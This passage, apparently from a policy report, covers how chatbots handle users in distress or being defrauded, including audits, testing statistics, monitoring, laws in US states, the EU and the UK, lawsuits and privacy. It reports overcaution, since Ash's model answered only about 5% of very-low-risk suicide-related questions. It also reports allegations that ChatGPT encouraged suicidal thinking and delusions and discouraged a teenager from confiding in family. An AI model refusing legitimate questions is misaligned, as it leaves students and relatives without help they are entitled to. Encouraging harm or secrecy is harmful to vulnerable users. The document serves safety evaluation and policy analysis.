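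These settings depend on knowing the user's age. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules, and an adult misclassified as a teenager may get advice to talk to a parent who has died. When the user's age is uncertain, "someone you trust" is a safer suggestion than "your mum or dad". The tests also cover only cases where the protections are switched on, so they don't measure how many teenagers never receive them.

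### Free text in firms' chatbots

Some customer-service chatbots offer only buttons, such as "Card", "Payments" and "Something else". The customer who sent £4,000 to a "safe account" would probably press "Payments" and receive an article about transfer times. The customer could not type "Have I been stupid?", so the bank would not learn from the chat that anything was wrong.

A text box lets customers explain a problem in their own words, but it doesn't help if the software only matches those words to the existing menu topics. A customer who types "I moved money because your security team rang me" might still get the article on transfers. The bot needs to run each message through detectors for both fraud and distress before it picks a topic. Customers also type sensitive details that the firm didn't ask for, which it then has to store properly or delete.

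A button labelled "I think I've been scammed" is quick to press for someone who is shaking. It works in any language the bank has translated it into, and the chatbot can't misread it. A bank should keep the button visible next to the text box throughout the chat.

### Which evidence counts for most

The different kinds of evidence for these changes are not equally strong. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

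| Evidence | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on written tests | OpenAI's 77% to 91% | Whether real users write like the test |
| Audits of real conversations | 20,000 conversations with Ash | Whether the reply made any difference |
| Trials that measure what users say or choose | ScamPilot's test of scam recognition | Whether they would do the same in real danger |
| Trials that measure outcomes | Koko's count of people who used a crisis service | Often, what happened to those who dropped out |

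A large, careful audit can be more useful than a small trial. But test scores cannot show that fewer people hurt themselves or lost money, because no one in the tests was at risk of either.

System cards belong in the top row and are useful for comparing one version of a model with the next. OpenAI reports in its card for Astra that the model improved on conversations where no single message reveals a danger, while refusing fewer legitimate requests. That combination is more reassuring than a higher safety score alone, which a model could get by refusing everything. But the developer chose the cases, wrote the rules and ran the grader, and its users can't check any of these.

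### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 Ash conversations with real rather than invented users, all of whom had agreed to let researchers use their data. The reviewing model flagged 800 of the conversations. Two clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had missed, and they agreed in 97% of cases.

All three cases in which the user got no crisis resources concerned self-harm, and none was clear-cut. In one, the user typed only an abbreviation in the last message of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash named no service but helped the user until the urge passed, and the user later left feedback thanking it for that help. The audit counted this conversation as a failure, even though it may have worked well for the user.

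The failure rate depends on what one divides by:

| Three failures out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the reviewing model flagged | 0.38% |
| At most 536 with real signs of risk | At least 0.56% |

The 0.015% is the least useful figure because most users were never at risk, so Ash couldn't have failed them in this way. Stamatis and colleagues use the 0.38%, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged conversations. Excluding those raises the rate to 0.56%. All three rates are lower bounds because nobody checked most of the conversations that the reviewing model had cleared.

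Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, led this audit, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be, although a New York University ethics board approved it and the paper describes the misses in unusual detail. The results also may not apply to a general assistant, because people open Ash to talk about their mental health and may be more direct about it than someone who came for help with a letter.

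The audit did not measure how often Ash offered crisis resources to people who didn't need them, but the same paper contains a hint that this could be a problem. The model behind Ash directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as questions about national statistics. Three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them. A student writing an essay would get little help from Ash, and a worried relative might not get much either, since the model directly answered only 27% of the low-risk questions. Ash's good safety record may be partly due to a level of caution that would be unacceptable in a general assistant.

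### Trials with users

The Koko trial is the most relevant to people in danger because it compared two versions of a real app and recorded what users said they did next. But KokoBot offered only a menu of short replies, so the trial supports asking people what is stopping them, not free conversation with a modern language model.

Stamatis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and distress. Lower depression scores after some weeks are a real benefit, but they don't show what a chatbot should do when someone is thinking of suicide. Stamatis and colleagues call for studies of outcomes, including how safety measures affect whether people seek help.

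Self-harm itself is hard to study because it is fairly rare over a short period, even among people at risk. Suppose 1% of flagged users would seriously harm themselves within a month, and a better reply would prevent a fifth of those cases. A trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that large is far beyond most universities but not OpenAI, whose October 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

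A large provider could compare two replies that clinicians consider equally acceptable, such as giving the helpline before or after asking about safety, so that nobody would receive care that experts thought was worse. Finding out what happened to users afterwards would be harder, because people in crisis often don't answer surveys. Koko lost nearly 59% of its users to follow-up this way. Some participants might let researchers check their hospital records, but they may differ from those who refuse.

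Banks can measure their results more easily. A bank could show a new warning to a random half of the customers who ask about an unusual transfer, then count the payments that each group later reports as fraud. It should also count genuine payments that the warning delayed or stopped. The bank already holds all these figures, so the trial needs no survey.

### What to test before a release

A company needs a fixed set of test conversations that it runs before every change, including a change to a single line of the system prompt. The same set can cover distress and fraud:

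| Part of the test set | Distress | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage | A hint, an open disclosure, a refusal of help, immediate danger | Before paying, money moving, after the loss, a recovery scam |
| Ordinary messages | Grief, song lyrics, crime novels, jokes about work | Real tax letters, genuine refunds, first purchases of cryptocurrency |
| Long conversations | Signs spread over dozens of messages or several days | Weeks of friendly contact before talk of an investment |
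| Someone else at risk | A worried sister | A son whose mother is sending money |
| Both at once | A user in despair over a debt | A victim who says life isn't worth living |

Native speakers with clinical or fraud experience should write the cases for each language, and the company should publish scores by language. A single average could hide the fact that a chatbot works well in English but badly in Polish.

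Ordinary messages matter as much as dangerous ones in testing. Anthropic builds its single-message tests from clearly risky, clearly harmless and ambiguous messages. The ambiguous messages are the most informative, because a model that has become either too cautious or too relaxed will do badly on them.

Anthropic also tests the model with and without the app's instructions, and other companies should do the same. Testing the model without them can reveal weaknesses that the instructions hide, while testing the complete product, with its filters, banners and handovers, shows what the user gets. Someone should also call the phone numbers the chatbot gives users to check that they work.

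An LLM judge can grade most of the replies, while two clinicians or fraud specialists separately check a sample that includes replies the judge has passed. If the judge catches 80% of the bad replies and never fails a good one, nine reported failures per 100 replies mean that about 11 were bad. The company should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge.

### How many tests are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. Suppose a chatbot really fails in 1% of cases. The chance that it gets through 300 independent tests without a failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

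0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one in 20 chatbots with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 300 tests without a failure. So after 300 tests with no failures, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

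The tests also have to be independent. Running 30 conversations ten times each produces 300 results but covers only 30 situations. Repeats are useful for checking whether the chatbot is consistent, but testers need new situations to learn how widely its good behaviour extends.

In the Ash audit, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found no real case that the reviewing model had missed. By the same rule, the true share of conversations with a missed case could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 in 20,000. Ash may well have given many of the users in those conversations crisis resources anyway.

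Comparing two versions takes even more tests. Anthropic would need about 720 conversations with each version to reliably detect a rise in failures from 6 in 100 to 10 in 100. The margins of error in its results for Fable 5.1 are about what one would expect from 50 conversations, and a test of that size would probably miss such a rise.

### Monitoring after a release

Tests run before a release can't cover scams or teenage slang that emerge afterwards. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that live measurements can detect changes in how people use its models. Its written tests are closer to the worst case, typically using very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. A company needs both kinds of measurement and shouldn't expect their results to match.

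Random sampling alone is a slow way to find errors. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 messages to find 300. Reviewers can work more efficiently by reading a sample of the conversations that the detector flagged, and then using a second, independent detector to look for missed cases among the rest, as the Ash audit did. They should still read some conversations that neither detector flagged, because both may miss the same cases. Each month, the company can report its missed cases, false alarms and poor replies separately for distress and fraud. It should remove names from the conversations and limit who can read them.

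A bank can also use refund claims to find disclosures that its chatbot missed. If a customer reports a £4,000 scam on Tuesday, the bank can check whether they asked the chatbot about the payment on Monday. If they asked how long the transfer would take and the chatbot gave a helpful answer only to that question, it missed a disclosure that the customer would not mention in a complaint.

When a company learns of a serious failure, it should save the whole conversation and the versions of the model, instructions and filters that were running. Reviewers can then work out whether the detector missed the danger, the model replied poorly, a filter removed a good reply or the handover reached nobody, each of which needs a different repair. The team should add several variations of the conversation to the test set, since a model can learn to handle one exact wording and still fail on another. One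 named person should have the authority to withdraw an update the same day, without waiting for the review to finish.

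## What law and regulators require

Since 5 November 2025, companies that offer AI companions in New York have had to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. A similar law took effect in California on 1 January 2026. Neither law requires a chatbot to ask about the user's safety, continue the conversation or recognise fraud, so complying with both doesn't ensure a good reply.

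### Crisis protocols in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from letting people use a companion chatbot unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a hotline, and the company must publish the details online. These duties protect adults as well as children.

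The scope of the California law is less clear. It defines the chatbots it covers by their ability to give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, although a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. The operator of a general assistant that remembers its users would be unwise to assume that the assistant is exempt.

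New York defines AI companions more narrowly. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, as published by Public.Law, a system qualifies only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never asks about emotions unprompted could therefore fall outside the definition. The law also excludes tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

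Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity for detection or specifies whether a hint counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) does at least require the company to try to detect such thoughts. A keyword list that misses the dog's owner might once have passed as a reasonable effort, but that becomes harder to argue as better detectors become common.

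From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be a poor measure of safety. If every alarm led to a referral, the hypothetical classifier from the opening section would produce 11,335 referrals, but the total would not show how many of the people referred were at risk or how many at-risk people the classifier had missed.

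### New rules for children

In September 2026, California passed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar helpline. The company must tell the child about any alert, and the duty to notify does not apply if an alert would put the child at risk of serious harm. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

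Children will be limited to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change those limits. The law contains no express exception for a crisis. If a 15-year-old mentions suicide after 58 minutes, the company will need a way to connect them to a person before the session closes.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals California's existing rules for minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but most of the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. The crisis protocol for all users continues in the meantime.

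Adam's Law is one of the few chatbot laws that address financial harm. It requires companies that allow child users to assess foreseeable physical and financial harm to them before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. A company could reasonably include scams in that assessment.

New York went further in October with the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, including general assistants that the state's earlier law may not cover. It bans a dozen features for minors, including flattery, claims to have feelings and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The same restrictions apply to adults unless the company has used an approved method to establish that they are not minors.

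Jim Steyer of the watchdog Common Sense Media called New York's ban on "unsafe" chatbot behavior with children the strongest such law in the country (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, warned that several of the law's terms are broad or undefined, so companies may not know when an ordinary responsive reply becomes illegal.

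| Law | In force | Main duty | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Maintain a crisis protocol and refer users | Injured users can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect risk and refer users | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Adam's Law | Most duties from 1 July 2027 | Add crisis support, time limits and risk assessments for children | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional; families can also sue |
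| New York's law on minors | 1 January 2027 | Remove the banned features | Up to $25,000 per violation, and possible destruction of unlawfully obtained data |

The state attorney general enforces both New York laws. The daily penalty comes from the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*.

### Other American states

Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect during 2027. Most require disclosure that the user is talking to AI and controls on self-harm for everyone, with extra protection for minors, a structure described in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

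The crisis protocols differ in what they cover. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* notes that Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. A company that operates nationally would find it simplest to cover all of these everywhere, but its chatbot needs to respond differently to someone threatening a neighbour than to someone who has stopped eating.

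Six states also have laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app maker. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology firms have sought safety rules that would exempt some of their main products. Such exemptions matter because many people confide their distress in general assistants rather than in products sold as companions.

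### The EU and the UK

The EU has no direct equivalent of the American crisis protocols. Its AI Act requires companies to tell users they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion designed to pressure lonely people into spending money might break that rule, but a chatbot that fails to detect that a user is suicidal probably would not, because that failure is not exploitation.

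Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for social media and search. Ofcom, which enforces it, explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot that does neither can fall outside the Act. Companies covered by the Act must deal with illegal content, such as encouragement to suicide, and protect children from material that promotes self-harm. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. Those duties concern what a chatbot produces, so they would not by themselves require it to recognise what a user might be planning.

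### What banks must do

California and New York both exempt customer-service bots from their companion-chatbot laws, so a bank's main duties come from financial regulation. In the UK, the FCA relies on its existing rules to regulate AI. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, applies whether a person or a chatbot answers the customer. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and give them the support they need.

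In its 2021 guidance, the FCA describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm does not take appropriate care. It expects firms to understand these customers' needs, respond to them and monitor the results.

Neither document lists the words a bank's bot should detect. But banks know that criminals pose as their security teams, so if a customer mentions a "safe account" and the bot answers with transfer times, the harm is foreseeable. A bank that measures only how quickly its bot closes conversations would also struggle to show that vulnerable customers get good outcomes.

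In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that a bank's chatbot may fail to recognise that a customer is disputing a transaction or using another legal right. Customers don't need to use the word "dispute". Federal rules on electronic payments let them report an error orally or in writing, generally within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank then usually has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 calendar days from the report if it provisionally returns the money.

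A bank's chatbot should treat any message like "I never made this payment" as a possible dispute, record when it arrived and pass it to staff. If the bot instead explains how to read a statement, the deadline may already be running while nobody at the bank is investigating.

The CFPB's warning is not binding because the agency published it in a research report, not a rule. The CFPB also withdrew much of its formal guidance in May 2025, 67 documents in all. Banks still have a duty to investigate under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the regulation that implements it.

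New York's law on minors exempts a customer-service bot only if it cannot respond on other topics. A bank might lose the exemption if its bot discusses suicidal thoughts with a 16-year-old account holder, which gives banks an odd incentive to limit such conversations. Until the attorney general clarifies this, a short prepared reply that gives the 988 number and brings in a member of staff looks safer than an open-ended conversation.

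### Money advice from general assistants

Someone who asks ChatGPT where to put their savings has much less protection than someone who asks a bank. In the UK, a firm generally needs FCA authorisation to recommend a particular investment to a particular person, but not to give general information. A general assistant can do both in a single reply. If its maker is not authorised, the Consumer Duty does not apply, and a user who loses money usually can't complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

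The gap between the legal duties of banks and those of chatbots is clearest in cases of fraud. When a customer asks how to turn cash into Bitcoin to pay a tax bill, a bank has to consider the foreseeable harm, but no equivalent financial rule requires a chatbot without financial authorisation to warn the same person.

The FCA set up the Mills Review in January 2026, led by Sheldon Mills, to advise its board on how AI could change retail financial services and how regulation may need to adapt. General assistants are difficult for the review to address because the FCA can change its rules for authorised firms, but the government and Parliament decide which activities need authorisation. Bringing every answer about money within the rules would be a mistake, because an assistant might then refuse to explain how to report a scam in case the answer counted as regulated advice, which would leave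 a victim worse off.

### Lawsuits over replies to people in crisis

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, a mother whose 14-year-old son had died alleged that a companion chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship and failed to respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The company denied liability and argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

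Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and has argued that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither claim is a court finding. Counting referrals is also a weak measure of safety, since a chatbot could give a helpline number 100 times and still say something dangerous in between.

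State governments have used consumer protection law against OpenAI. Levy reports that eight states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, although OpenAI had presented it as safe. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

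Under the states' approach, a company's public claims could matter as much as its chatbot's replies. A company that advertises parental alerts, for example, needs evidence that the alerts arrive.

### When detection conflicts with privacy

To detect suicidal thoughts, a company has to analyse what people write about their mental health. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK treats this as health data, which companies may not process unless a specific exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but someone in despair may never have given it. Another allows processing to protect a person's life, but only if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it is a poor basis for scanning everyone's messages.

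The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows some processing of personal data without consent to safeguard children and adults at risk. A separate provision covers protecting the finances of people who are less able to do so themselves because of illness, injury or disability. The company still has to show that the processing is necessary. Reading a message to decide whether to show a helpline is easier to justify than keeping a permanent profile of the user's moods.

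The main American health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to general assistants. State laws can be stricter. Washington already restricts the collection of consumer health data without consent, and its new chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

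New York's laws conflict most sharply. An earlier law still requires AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, but the state's law on minors bans a chatbot from using information about a user's health or well-being that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. If a 16-year-old writes about despair on Monday and asks for help with a farewell note on Thursday, the chatbot may not use Monday's message to interpret Thursday's. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for this situation. The law on minors also bans unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user, which could make a chatbot less likely to ask the teenager how they are feeling.

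The bans have a sensible purpose, because a companion can also use remembered moods and intimate questions to make a child dependent on it. Adam's Law in California deals with the problem better, because it switches off memory between conversations by default but lets a chatbot use information necessary for the child's safety. New York could add the same exception without letting companies use the information to keep children talking.

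After certain serious incidents, Adam's Law requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and forbids deleting the child's account during that time. Parents and courts may need these records to find out what happened, but the records are also among the most sensitive data a company could leak. The company should store them separately from ordinary chat logs, restrict access to the few people who handle such cases, and never use them for advertising or model training.
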